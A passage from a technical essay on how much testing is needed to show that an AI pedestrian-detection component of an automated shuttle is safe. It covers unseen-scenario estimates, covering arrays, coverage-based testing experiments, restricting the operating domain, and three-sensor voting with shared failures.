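Most of these numbers are close to those for a failure-free test. The formula for such a test, ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*), gives 2,994, 29,956 and 299,572 for the three rows. When the hypothetical type is much rarer than the known ones, the collector has usually seen all the known types before it appears, so their number hardly matters. Tripling the motorway types from 15 to 45 raised the first figure only from 2,991 to 3,001. The 30 city types needed more samples in the first two rows because about half of them were also very rare.

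In the example with 45 types and 50,000 samples, 46,561 samples were enough for 99 percent confidence of seeing a type with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Hauer and colleagues concluded that the list was complete except for rarer types. They calculated that a type with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would require 512,982 samples, so collection would have to continue.

The rule gives an upper bound on the probability of one missing type, but the shuttle's developers need a bound on the total probability of all missing types. They can get one with the same number of encounters if they write the list first and then check it against new data. If 29,956 new encounters all fit the list, the total probability of everything outside it is at most 1 in 10,000 at 95 percent confidence. If they built the list from those same encounters, every encounter would fit automatically, so they would need the Good–Turing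 estimate instead.

Hauer and colleagues acknowledge that the hypothetical probability is difficult to choose in advance and that the rule assumes independent samples. They also warn that more driving in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal scenarios that occur in the mountains.

In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) applied the rule to highD, a public dataset of vehicle movements that drones recorded above German motorways. They trained a neural network to sort the scenarios into a chosen number of groups instead of writing the categories by hand. They describe a trade-off between the quality of the groups and the amount of data needed to call the catalogue complete.

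### Variety within a class

A dataset can include every type of situation and event but still miss some of the variation within each type. It might include braking, for example, but no hard braking from high speed. De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019) studied this part of the problem in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*. They divided driving into activities such as braking and changing lane, and asked whether they had recorded enough of each activity to know how it varies.

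Their data came from 60 hours of ordinary driving by 20 people and contained about 2,800 braking activities, excluding full stops. They described each by its average deceleration, the drop in speed and the final speed. To estimate how often each combination occurs, they placed a small bell curve on every recorded activity and added the curves together. They then estimated the remaining error as

*J*(*n*) = (*h*⁴/4) ∫ (∇²*f̂*)² d*x* + μ/(*nh*ᵈ)

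where *f̂* is the estimated distribution, *h* the width of the bell curves, *d* the number of quantities and μ a constant. The first term is the error from blurring the data with wide curves, and the second is the error from having too few data points. On artificial data with a known distribution, *J* followed the true error closely but was somewhat too high.

In the study, reaching an error of 0.003 would take about 800 braking activities if deceleration was independent of the other two quantities, and about 28,000, ten times the number recorded, if all three depended on one another. The study suggests an error of about 0.01 for studying normal driving and 0.001 for edge cases. Extending its fitted curves to 0.001 gives about 54,000 activities under the first assumption and 13 million under the second, or roughly 1,200 and 270,000 hours of driving at the rate in the data. Such a long extrapolation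 is only a rough guide, but it shows that the amount of driving needed depends strongly on an assumption about three simple quantities, and a camera image depends on far more than three.

The method also can't reveal an activity that nobody has defined. De Gelder and colleagues compare the method to studying the limbs and organs of known animals, and leave the search for unknown species to later work.

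### A heavy tail of failures

Developers usually fix the failures they find, so the unseen ones matter most when failures are spread over many rare situations. Suppose the shuttle's component fails in 100,000 different situations, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per encounter. The total is 10⁻⁴, which equals the shuttle's limit. Ten million encounters, or 100 million hours of service, would reveal about 1,000 of these situations. Fixing all of them would lower the failure rate by only about 1 percent, because the other 99,000 would remain.

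If the same total came from 100 situations with a probability of 10⁻⁶ each, each would appear about ten times in ten million encounters. Fixing them would remove almost the whole failure rate.

The Good–Turing estimate can help developers distinguish these cases if they apply it to kinds of failure instead of kinds of encounter. In the first case, about 990 kinds of failure appear exactly once, so the estimated rate of failures of new kinds is 990 in 10 million, or 0.99 in 10,000. In the second case, hardly any appear only once, so the estimate is close to zero. A growing list of failures that never recur is therefore a warning that repairs are making little difference.

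Koopman (2018) made this argument in *Software Risk and Autonomy* using miles driven. In his example, a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and its makers test it for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, they see each about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, they see only 1 percent of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million to 1.01 million miles. In a post from the same year, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he concluded that a "drive/fail/fix" process might never be enough and that vehicles would need to detect when they had met something new.

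*Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), a later essay by Koopman, adds that a surprise need not contain anything unusual. A person, a pole and a stop sign are present both when someone rests a hand on a fixed stop sign and when a road worker holds one on a pole. In the first case the car should stop and then go, but in the second it should wait until the worker turns the sign. Koopman also doubts that retraining always works, and cites a March 2026 report about a school district that tried without success to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses.

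The argument assumes that the tail is heavy and that each repair fixes only one situation. Koopman himself put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on a 2018 slide. An early perception system that his team tested had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data lacked rain and construction sites, so new images of yellow raincoats might also have helped it recognise road workers. If each repair in the shuttle example also fixed 50 other situations chosen at random, the 1,000 repairs would lower the failure rate by about 40 percent instead of 1 percent. The forum essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues against expecting this, on the grounds that each rare problem is qualitatively different from the others. Developers can measure the effect by holding back some of the failures they find and checking whether repairs to the rest fix those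 too.

A heavy tail also doesn't imply a high accident rate. Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over hundreds of millions of miles, whatever the shape of their tail. Koopman responds that such services are a hybrid of computer and human, because the cars can request help from remote assistants in situations they can't interpret. That help is of little use when the camera component misses a pedestrian, because the miss doesn't trigger a request.

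### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that the main difficulty is the rarity of dangerous events in an environment with a vast number of variables. Most of the available data therefore contain very little information about these events. Improving safety makes this worse, because it leaves fewer dangerous events to learn from. They argue that the shape of the tail is not essential.

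Liu and Feng's argument concerns training, in which a network averages, over a batch of examples, the changes to its weights that would improve its performance on each. Suppose that only a share ρ of the examples involves danger, and that the changes from the rest average out to zero but still add noise. They prove that setting the contributions of those other examples to zero leaves the average the same and reduces its variance by a factor of at least 1/ρ. If one example in a million involves danger, ordinary training has at least a million times the variance and needs correspondingly more data for an equally precise step. The proof assumes that dangerous and ordinary examples produce changes of similar size, which is roughly true only early in training.

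They also say that methods for unbalanced data usually handle common classes up to about 1,000 times as frequent as rare ones, but that in safety-critical perception the ratio often exceeds a million.

The curse of rarity differs from Koopman's problem. If all the shuttle's failures came from one situation with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the curse of rarity would still apply, but developers could collect or create more examples of that situation and fix the fault once. Liu and Feng propose remedies of this kind, along with models that generalise better and vehicles that get into fewer dangerous situations. In an earlier version of their article, Liu and Feng (2022) explain that crashes alone are not enough for training and that the data should include near misses, in which the vehicle avoided a crash.

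University of Michigan Engineering (2023) reported that virtual traffic trained on rare dangerous events could speed up testing by thousands of times. Its *Self driving cars near miss driving data can expedite AV algorithm training* (2026) reported that researchers improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90 percent by combining near misses with failures in simulated training data. These methods make known kinds of danger more frequent in testing and training. Koopman objected in 2018 that simulation tests only what someone has thought of, so it doesn't reduce the number of kinds of danger nobody has imagined.

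### What can mislead the estimates

The Good–Turing estimate depends on how the developers divide encounters into classes. If the shuttle's developers used only "day" and "night", no class would appear just once, so the estimated unseen probability would be zero. If they treated every coat pattern as a separate class, nearly every encounter would be new. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a database with only the categories "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road" easily reaches full coverage. Developers have no agreed set of classes to start from. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025), a review, found no standard definitions for corner cases and judged that existing public datasets of rare events do not capture their full range.

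Labelling errors affect this estimate more than they would an ordinary average. If the people sorting the 10,000 encounters mistakenly give each of 50 routine ones its own class, they add 50 classes that appear once, and the estimate rises from 1.2 to 1.7 percent.

Counting one event many times can make the estimate of what remains unseen too low. *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* reports that a power cut in San Francisco stalled hundreds of Waymo's cars in December 2025, although the fleet had already driven more than 100 million miles. If each car had logged the outage as a separate encounter, "street without power" would have appeared hundreds of times and looked like a familiar class. The outage was a single event, so it should count once when estimating how often something new will happen.

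Like a measured failure rate, the estimates hold only while conditions stay the same. In a December 2025 message to the System Safety mailing list, Koopman warned that any software update or change in the operating environment may invalidate earlier experience. A new bus stop changes which pedestrians the shuttle meets, so the estimate of the unseen probability may no longer hold. A software update does not change the pedestrians, but it may change which of them the component misses, which would affect estimates based on kinds of failure.

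Finally, someone has to notice that an encounter is new. Hauer and colleagues used six city types from a study whose researchers had defined them by hand and assigned every recording to one of them, so no seventh type could be discovered. Roßberg and colleagues used a network that assigns each scenario to the nearest existing group, however distant. A pedestrian detector can make the same mistake by reporting a person in a carnival costume as a parked van, or by reporting nothing. If the developers build their list of classes from the detector's output, the person in costume never enters the count, and the unseen probability looks smaller than it is.

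## Is it enough to cover combinations of conditions?

Recorded driving contains only the combinations of conditions that traffic and weather happen to produce. Testers who stage or simulate encounters can choose the combinations. They can't test every one, since 20 conditions with five values each have 9.5 × 10¹³ combinations, but a few tests can cover every combination of values for any two or three conditions. In conventional software, this exposes most faults. Whether it works as well for a learned vision component depends on how such a component fails.

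### Covering arrays

The shuttle's developers might describe an encounter by four yes-or-no conditions: whether it is night, whether it is raining, whether the pedestrian is a child, and whether the pedestrian is partly hidden. The four conditions have 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Any two conditions have only four combinations, and five tests can include all four combinations for every pair.

| Test | Night | Rain | Child | Partly hidden |
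|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | no |

This is a covering array, a small set of tests that includes every combination of values of any *t* conditions at least once. Here *t* is 2. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the developers would need eight tests to include every combination of three conditions.

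The saving grows with the number of conditions. Twenty conditions form 190 pairs. If each condition has five values, each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 4,750 combinations in total. Each test sets all 20 conditions, so it covers 190 of these combinations, and the developers need at least 25 tests. They may need more, because tests often repeat combinations. Colbourn, Martirosyan and colleagues, in *Products of Mixed Covering Arrays of Strength Two*, construct arrays of the following sizes.

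| Conditions with five values each | Tests that cover every pair |
|---|---|
| up to 6 | 25 |
| up to 35 | 45 |
| up to 205 | 65 |
| up to 1,200 | 85 |
| up to 7,025 | 105 |

45 tests are therefore enough for 20 conditions. Every 20 additional tests allow almost six times as many conditions, whereas the number of full combinations grows fivefold with each added condition.

Covering triples takes more tests than covering pairs. Twenty conditions with five values each have 142,500 triples of values, and one test includes 1,140 of them, so at least 125 tests are needed. A randomly chosen test has a 1 in 125 chance of including any given triple, so at every stage some test must include at least 1/125 of the triples still missing. Developers who always choose such a test will finish within 1,478 tests. The best arrays are probably much smaller, since the same argument gives 208 tests for pairs,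 where 45 are enough. Colbourn and colleagues give an example in which two components have four settings and 18 have three, which makes about 6.2 billion combinations. They cover all pairs with 19 tests and all triples with 90.

Covering arrays are especially useful for rare pairs. If two conditions each occur independently in 1 of 1,000 encounters, they occur together in one encounter in a million. A covering array is certain to include that pair, while the 29,956 random encounters required for the shuttle's failure-rate claim would have only a 3 percent chance of including it.

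### Few factors in conventional software

The case for covering only pairs or triples of conditions comes from records of software failures. *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (Kuhn, 2023) describes NIST's analysis of 15 years of US medical device recalls. A single factor, such as a pressure below 10, caused 65 percent of the software faults. One or two factors, such as a pressure below 10 combined with a volume above 300, accounted for 96 percent. Faults in browsers, servers, databases and network software often involved more factors than those in medical devices, but none involved more than six.

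Kuhn also found that single-factor failures make up a smaller share of failures in programs with more testing or more users, presumably because people have already found the simple ones. A mature product may therefore need tests that combine three or four factors, while a new one needs only pairs.

Conventional programs fail this way because they consist of branches. A program might run a faulty calculation whenever the pressure is below 10 and the volume above 300, regardless of its other inputs. Kuhn gives a rule that connects coverage of combinations to coverage of branches. Suppose the tests include a share *M* of the combinations of *t* inputs, and at least a share *B* of all such combinations triggers each branch. The tests then reach every branch if *M* + *B* > 1. For example, if the tests include 80 percent of the combinations, the remaining 20 percent can't contain all the triggers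 of a branch that 30 percent of combinations trigger.

A neural network applies the same sequence of multiplications and additions to every image, with no comparable branches, so a single image can exercise nearly all the code. NIST therefore argues that the code coverage measures aviation software makers depend on do not apply to neural networks, and that testers should measure coverage of input combinations instead.

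That is a good reason to measure inputs, but it doesn't show that two or three conditions are enough. A network's output depends on hundreds of thousands of pixel values together, and nothing in its structure confines a failure to a few conditions. Kuhn lists as an open research question whether failures of autonomous systems also involve few factors. The failure accounts he quotes involve only two or three. In one, a camera missed a white truck against a bright sky. In another, sensors missed signs, lane markings and pedestrians because of the car's changing angle in the rain and the direction of the sun. But these are only the factors that people noticed afterwards, and the software may have responded to others.

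### When a combination fails only sometimes

Even if a failure depends on only two conditions, one test of the pair may not reveal it. A faulty combination usually makes a conventional program fail every time, but it may only raise a detector's miss rate. If the shuttle's component misses 1 in 10 wheelchair users in fog, it has a 90 percent chance of passing a single test of that combination.

The developers would need 29 encounters of this kind for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one miss. They could run each of the 45 tests 29 times, varying details such as clothing and background, for a total of 1,305 tests. To find pairs with a miss rate of 1 in 100, they would need to run each test 299 times, for a total of 13,455. That is almost half as many as the 29,956 random encounters, although a crew or simulator can produce them without waiting for the right weather.

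Occasional failures also make it harder to find the cause. Kuhn describes a method that lists all combinations in the failed tests and removes those that also appear in a passed test. In the five-test example, suppose only test 3 fails, which has a partly hidden child on a dry night. The remaining pairs are dry weather at night, a child in dry weather, and a partly hidden pedestrian in dry weather. If the fault were always reproducible and involved two conditions, one of these pairs would have to be the cause.

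But the real problem might be that the component misses children at night half the time. Test 5 also had a child at night, and the component may have passed it by luck. The developers would then have ruled out the true cause and started looking for a problem with dry weather.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

Developers who cover only pairs of conditions rely on the component to work in larger combinations too. If it detects cyclists in fog, detects cyclists at dusk and works in fog at dusk, they expect it to detect a cyclist in fog at dusk.

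If each unusual value of a condition changed the detector's score by a fixed amount, regardless of the other conditions, then one baseline score and four changes for each of the 20 conditions, 81 numbers in all, would describe the detector's behaviour in all 9.5 × 10¹³ combinations. Adding a correction for every pair of unusual values would bring the total to 3,121 numbers, and adding corrections for triples would bring it to 76,081. The number of combinations matters only to the extent that the detector's behaviour departs from such a description. Developers can measure this departure by fitting the description to some combinations and checking its predictions for others.

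Experiments suggest that varied training images make such generalisation easier. In 2022, Madan and colleagues trained networks to recognise both objects and the camera angle, withholding some combinations of the two. Networks trained on a wider variety of combinations did better on the withheld ones, even with the same number of training images.

This weakens the pessimistic reading of Yuille and Liu's argument, that no sample can be large enough for a combinatorially large world. A network doesn't have to see every combination if it can learn the parts and combine them. Some doubt remains, because recognising one object from a new angle is much simpler than finding a half-hidden pedestrian in a busy street. But the result suggests that developers should count the combinations in their training data as well as the images.

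Kuhn gives the example of detecting aeroplanes in satellite photographs. One collection had 21,151 images of Southern California, and the other had 10,849 of Northern California. A network trained on the southern images did worse on the northern ones, but a network trained on the smaller, northern collection showed no such drop on the southern images.

To look for an explanation, researchers described each image by 12 features and divided each feature into three ranges, which gives 594 possible pairs of ranges from different features. Of the pairs that occurred in the northern collection, 12 percent never occurred in the southern one, while only 2 percent of the southern pairs were missing from the northern collection. The southern network was trained on more images, but those images covered a smaller share of the combinations it was later given.

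The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of only two collections. Northern and Southern California may also differ in ways that the 12 features leave out, and a pair of feature values that occurs in a single image counts as much as one that occurs in thousands. Kuhn says much more work is needed to establish how missing combinations affect accuracy.

### Defect-based testing

Coverage can guide the search for weaknesses even if it can't show that none remain. In conventional software, defect-based testing means designing tests to expose mistakes that programmers often make, such as dividing by zero. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) adapts this approach to learned components.

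In their method, developers first choose a measure of the test data, such as the share of pairs of conditions they include, and identify the kind of defect the measure should help to find. If the data fall short of a target, the developers add images, run the component on them, and look for a drop in performance, which they treat as a sign of useful tests. They can repeat the process with other measures, because each may expose a different kind of defect.

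Sahu and Carlan tried this on a program that recognises stop signs. The program missed 3.33 percent of the signs in the original German test images, which contained no snow, and 32.6 percent after Sahu and Carlan added artificial snow. In another test, they made small, calculated changes to images to make the program report stop signs that were not there, and succeeded in 25.82 percent of cases.

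Their second example was a program that marks railway track in photographs taken from trains and trams. They trained it on 4,200 images and tested it on 1,000. Using labels such as "human", "fence" and "traffic light", they found that the data included 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.7 percent. But people had chosen the labels by hand, and although the images showed sunny, rainy and cloudy weather, none showed fog. Artificial fog reduced the overlap between the areas the program marked and the correct ones from 57.68 to 43.87 percent. Developers could therefore cover almost every pair of labels and still leave out an ordinary kind of weather.

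A drop in performance can also mean that the new images are unrealistic. In their most extreme test, Sahu and Carlan altered images to produce combinations of activity inside the network that the original images had not. The program then missed 98.33 percent of the stop signs. Before trying to repair such a fault, developers need to check that a person can still see the sign and that a camera could record such an image. Sahu and Carlan recommend collecting real images where possible, but used artificial ones because their resources were limited.

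The figures are also not miss rates for real driving. If snow fell on 1 percent of the signs the program encountered and the artificial images were accurate, its overall miss rate would rise only from 3.33 to 3.62 percent.

### An experiment at a road junction

Seeded faults allow a direct comparison of methods for choosing tests, because the experimenters know which faults there are to find. *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Tahir and Alexander, 2021) describes such a comparison in a driving simulator. A car with one camera approached a T-junction, and another car crossed its path. A neural network searched the camera images for the other car, and the first car braked hard if the other appeared large enough and close enough to the centre of the image.

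Each test began with one of 12 combinations of the two cars' routes. Eight further conditions, including fog, rain and road friction, had six levels each, giving about 20 million possible situations. Tahir and Alexander chose 100 of them at random and another 100 by situation coverage, which tracks the situations included in earlier tests. Their program counted how often it had used each route combination and each level of each condition, and gave preference to those it had used least. This balanced the use of single values but did not guarantee that every pair of values would be tested together, as a covering array does.

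They then introduced three faults, one at a time. The first made the car ignore any detection in which the network's confidence was below 95 percent. The second made it brake only for a car in the exact centre of the image, and the third made it brake only for a car that was extremely close.

| Crashes in 100 runs | No seeded fault | Confidence fault | Centring fault | Distance fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
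| Random situations | 30 | 69 | 54 | 40 |
| Coverage-based situations | 30 | 58 | 51 | 37 |

The car crashed in 30 runs even without a seeded fault, partly because its software was simple and partly because the other car sometimes turned into it. Tahir and Alexander therefore attributed only the additional crashes to the three faults. These numbered 39, 24 and 10 with random situations, and 28, 21 and 7 with coverage-based ones. They concluded that the two methods triggered about the same number. Random selection triggered more for every fault, but chance could explain this. If the methods were equally good, a gap as large as the first fault's 69 total crashes to 58 would still occur in roughly one experiment in ten.

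Tahir and Alexander argue that coverage-based selection also gives more reliable crash rates for individual situations, because it spreads the tests evenly. With random selection, each route combination gets about eight of the 100 runs on average, and there is about a 10 percent chance that at least one combination gets two or fewer. An even spread prevents this, but eight runs are still not many. If the car crashes in four of them, its true crash rate could be anywhere from 16 to 84 percent.

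### Where the faults lie

The seeded faults could appear on any route and in any weather, so spreading the tests evenly offered little benefit. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically how the better method depends on where a fault lies.

They start with a system that has a single fault, which causes a failure in a share *q* of real situations. If the tests reveal the fault, the developers repair it completely. After *t* random tests, the expected failure probability is *q* times the chance that every test missed the fault:

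*q* · (1 − *q*)ᵗ

If the developers instead divide the situations into classes and run *tᵢ* tests in class *i*, where each test has a chance *dᵢ* of revealing the fault, the expected failure probability is

*q* · (1 − *d*₁)^*t*₁ · (1 − *d*₂)^*t*₂ · …

For the shuttle, suppose a fault causes a miss in 1 of 10,000 encounters. The developers can run at most 10,000 tests. They can either draw them all at random from operation or run ten in each of 1,000 situation classes.

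| Where the fault lies | Share of encounters in that class | Miss rate in that class | Chance that random tests overlook it | Chance that ten tests per class overlook it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a rare class | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2 | 37% | 0.1% |
| In a common class | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 99% |

Both faults contribute equally to the shuttle's failure probability. Equal testing of all classes is very likely to find the first and very unlikely to find the second, because it runs only ten tests on a class that makes up a tenth of all encounters. The two methods are about equally effective when the affected class makes up 1 in 1,000 encounters, the same as its share of the tests. If a fault affects every class equally, testing by class is better only if the testers choose cases within the classes that are more likely than ordinary encounters to reveal it.

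Developers don't know in advance where their system's faults are, so they have reason to use both methods. With 5,000 random tests and five tests per class, the shuttle's developers would have about a 2 percent chance of missing the rare fault and a 60 percent chance of missing the common one.

Zhao and colleagues also question whether the number of faults found is a good measure of success. They cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60 percent of the faults each caused a failure only about once every 5,000 years of operation. Fixing a thousand such faults would improve reliability only as much as fixing one that causes a failure every five years. Random tests tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, while tests designed for coverage may find many rare ones. Rare faults still matter to small groups, such as wheelchair users, whose risk may not show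 in the average failure rate.

### Passing hard tests and failing easier ones

Passing a test in the hardest situation can replace tests in easier ones only if the autopilot behaves consistently, which *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* calls rationality. The study tested eight openly available autopilots for this in a simulator, four with separate modules for tasks such as planning and four that used AI to drive from end to end.

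In the tests, a car had to join a road, change lane or cross a junction ahead of an approaching vehicle, and then stop behind a stationary one. The researchers varied the distances to the two vehicles. Larger distances give the car more time and room, so any manoeuvre that is safe at short distances is also safe at longer ones. An autopilot that succeeds in one test should therefore succeed in the same test with larger distances.

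All four end-to-end autopilots broke this rule in one or two of the four types of scenario. In those scenarios, 1.7 to 7.3 percent of test cases ended in a safety failure even though the autopilot had already passed a harder situation. Apollo was the only modular autopilot to fail in this way, in 3.9 percent of its lane-change tests.

When a car passes through many positions and speeds in one successful test, testers may count all of them as tested. This relies on a second assumption, that the car would behave the same way if a test started from one of those intermediate states. In braking tests, seven of the eight autopilots behaved differently. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when it began braking at 27.5 metres per second than when it slowed through that speed after starting at 30.

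In one junction test, the Carla autopilot started at 5 metres per second, accelerated and crossed safely ahead of the approaching vehicle. The researchers then started a second test from the point in that run when the autopilot had travelled 2.7 metres and reached 6.3 metres per second, with the approaching vehicle in the same position as it was then. This time the autopilot accelerated more gently and collided with the vehicle.

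These were tests of whole autopilots, and many of the failures may come from how the autopilots choose manoeuvres. The tests do not measure how often a camera component misses a pedestrian in an easy situation. A detector can still break the same rule, as the sofa detector did when its score fell and rose as the camera angle changed. The shuttle's developers therefore need to test easy encounters as well as hard ones. The five-test array at the start of this section doesn't do this, because none of its tests has a child in dry weather by day, which is probably the most common kind of encounter with a child.

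### From coverage to a failure probability

Zhao and colleagues point out that even a test set with 100 percent coverage by some criterion leaves the remaining risk unknown, and that the percentage depends on how testers divide quantities such as speed into ranges. Coverage alone therefore can't show when developers have tested enough.

Even if the shuttle's 45 tests were random encounters, completing them without a miss would show, at 95 percent confidence, only that the failure probability is at most 6.4 percent, which is about 640 times the target. The tests are also far from random. Suppose each of the 20 conditions has one usual value, which it takes in 90 percent of encounters, and four unusual ones. If the conditions are independent, a real encounter has two unusual values on average, while a test from an array that uses all five values equally often has an average of 16. The chance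 that a real encounter would have 16 or more is about 3 in 10 trillion.

This makes it hard to avoid Wiesbrock's objection that samples chosen to cover combinations are unrepresentative. Reweighting the results would not help, because nearly every test would get a weight close to zero. The array also combines so many difficulties in each test that a miss is weak evidence about any one of them.

A larger set of milder tests would be more informative. The developers could start with an encounter in which all 20 conditions have their usual values and then change one or two conditions at a time. That takes 1 + 80 + 3,040 = 3,121 tests and still covers every pair. No test has more than two unusual values, so the encounters resemble real ones more closely and the developers can trace a miss to a particular condition or pair. A simulator that runs 100 encounters a second would finish all 3,121 in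 about half a minute, or 299 runs of each in less than three hours.

Zhao and colleagues calculate a failure probability from tests chosen by class, using the same weighted sum that Wiesbrock used for cats and dogs. But with only one or two tests per class, the failure rates in that sum would be little more than guesses. After using the array to find and repair faults, the shuttle's developers would still need their 29,956 random encounters without a miss.

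Some targets are much stricter than the shuttle's. Sifakis (2026) judges in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee the rate of about one failure per 100 million hours that safety-critical systems require.

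## How can design and simulation reduce the testing needed?

An AI component that can't meet a strict target alone may still be part of a system that does. Developers can restrict where the system operates, combine several sensors, and use simulation to concentrate on dangerous encounters. Each measure replaces some testing with an assumption that needs its own evidence.

### Restricting the operational design domain

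The simplest way to shorten the list of situations is to keep the system out of some of them. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety framework behind the development and regulatory approval of BMW's first Level 3 system. At Level 3 the driver may look away while the car drives itself, but must take over on request. BMW's system works only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h. In a simplified example of such a system, Werling and colleagues also exclude rain, roadworks and motorway exits. They say that changing the product in this way usually reduces risk more than any other measure.

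The shuttle's developers could likewise run it only in daylight and dry weather. Their description of an encounter has five levels of light and five kinds of weather. If they keep two of each, the number of different encounters with a lone pedestrian falls from 39 million to 6.25 million. The restriction doesn't reduce the 62,500 kinds of pedestrian, because people also wear dark coats and step out from behind vans by day, so about 4 × 10¹⁵ different encounters with a family of three remain.

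The failure-rate test still takes 29,956 encounters, but the component's chance of passing, which requires no misses, rises from 5 to 22 percent because it misses 0.5 pedestrians in 10,000 by day, compared with 0.99 in 10,000 over day and night together.

Restricting the conditions in which a system operates can also make the target stricter. BMW's framework compares the system's injury rate with that of human drivers in the same conditions. If people seldom crash in those conditions, the system has to achieve a lower rate.

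Developers can omit from test drives any conditions in which the system is certain to be inactive. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* accepts this reduction, although it doubts most other ways of choosing test routes selectively. A clock can keep the shuttle from running at night. Fog is harder to exclude because it has to be detected. Suppose 1 percent of daytime encounters happen in fog, where the component misses 1 pedestrian in 10. Without a fog detector, these encounters would add 10 misses per 10,000 daytime encounters, ten times the whole target. To keep the shuttle within its target, the detector would have to stop it before about 95 percent of the fog encounters. If the detector uses the same camera as the component, it may miss the same thin fog that hides pedestrians.

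The system also needs a safe response when it reaches its limits. In the traffic-jam example, the car asks the driver to take over and stops in its lane if the driver doesn't respond in time. The condition that makes this response necessary can also make it fail. Werling and colleagues describe a slippery road that disturbs the steering and also weakens the braking needed for a safe stop.

### Three sensors and a vote

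For dangers that remain inside the ODD, the framework relies on redundancy. In one example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors (a camera, a lidar and a radar) detect the person early enough. A single faulty sensor therefore cannot prevent necessary braking or cause braking for a pedestrian who is not there.

In 1,000 representative encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Werling and colleagues estimate each sensor's failure probability as

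(misses + 1) / (encounters + 2)

which gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. This is the average failure probability, given the results, for someone who considered all values equally likely before the test. It avoids assigning a failure probability of zero to a sensor merely because it missed nobody in 1,000 encounters.

The vote fails when two or more sensors miss the same pedestrian. If the sensors fail independently, the probability of this is

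*p* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

The last term corrects for the first three terms, which count each triple miss three times. Testing the whole system as a black box would require about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, a hundred times as many.

The estimate is an average, but the shuttle's developers need an upper limit. To be 95 percent confident that none of the three failure probabilities exceeds the value they use, they would have to use about 4.1, 6.0 and 7.7 misses per 1,000 encounters. The vote would then fail in about 1 of 10,000 encounters, nine times the estimate. That is still roughly the shuttle's target, and it requires testing 1,000 encounters instead of 29,956.

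Redundancy also relaxes the requirement on the camera component, because the target applies to the three sensors together. If three independent sensors each miss 1 pedestrian in 175, the vote would fail in fewer than 1 of 10,000 encounters.

### When sensors fail together

These savings depend on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that in 1 of 10,000 encounters something, such as spray from a passing lorry, makes at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian. The table adds these shared failures to the example and shows how much improving the sensors would help.

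| Shared failures | Vote fails, per 100,000 encounters | The same, if every sensor's own miss rate is halved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11.1 | 10.3 |

In the last row, 90 percent of the failures are shared. Halving each sensor's own miss rate would remove three quarters of the failures if the sensors were independent, but here it removes only 7 percent.

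The 1,000 test encounters would probably not reveal the problem, because there is a 90 percent chance that they include no shared failure. To exclude a shared failure probability above 1 in 100,000 at 95 percent confidence, the developers need about 300,000 encounters in which all three sensors face the same pedestrian and no two miss. A black-box test of the whole vote would need as many encounters to support the same limit. The hundredfold saving therefore comes from assuming independence, which 1,000 encounters can't confirm.

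Sensors can also fail together without a shared fault, if the same situations impair them all. For example, three sensors might each miss 1 pedestrian in 500 overall, but only in heavy rain, which accounts for 1 percent of encounters. Each sensor then misses 1 in 5 pedestrians in heavy rain. Multiplying the average rates gives 1.2 failures of the vote per 100,000 encounters. The true figure is 104, even if the sensors fail independently within heavy rain.

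Werling and colleagues use different types of sensor and train each channel on its own data to make shared failures less likely, but they don't expect to eliminate them. They give the example of radar and lidar, which can both have trouble separating a stationary object from its background. Statistical models can allow for dependence between failures, but their parameters are hard to estimate because failures are so rare. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* adds that a second, fully independent channel is usually neither affordable nor desirable for a function as complex as emergency braking.

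### Finding shared causes

In BMW's framework, engineers look for shared causes by building a statistical model of each dangerous scenario. They first consider only conditions that affect the consequences of a mistake. Rain can make a late reaction more likely, but it doesn't change the harm in the resulting collision, so they can leave it out at this stage. Leaving out such conditions greatly reduces the number of scenarios.

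The engineers then multiply the frequency of each scenario by the chances of a wrong response, a collision and an injury. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with figures chosen more for clarity than realism. A tree falls into the gap between the car and the one ahead about six times in a billion hours, and a tenth of these accidents cause a severe injury. The resulting injury rate is 0.4 percent of the rate at which human drivers cause severe or fatal injuries in the example, so the engineers accept the risk without any safeguard.

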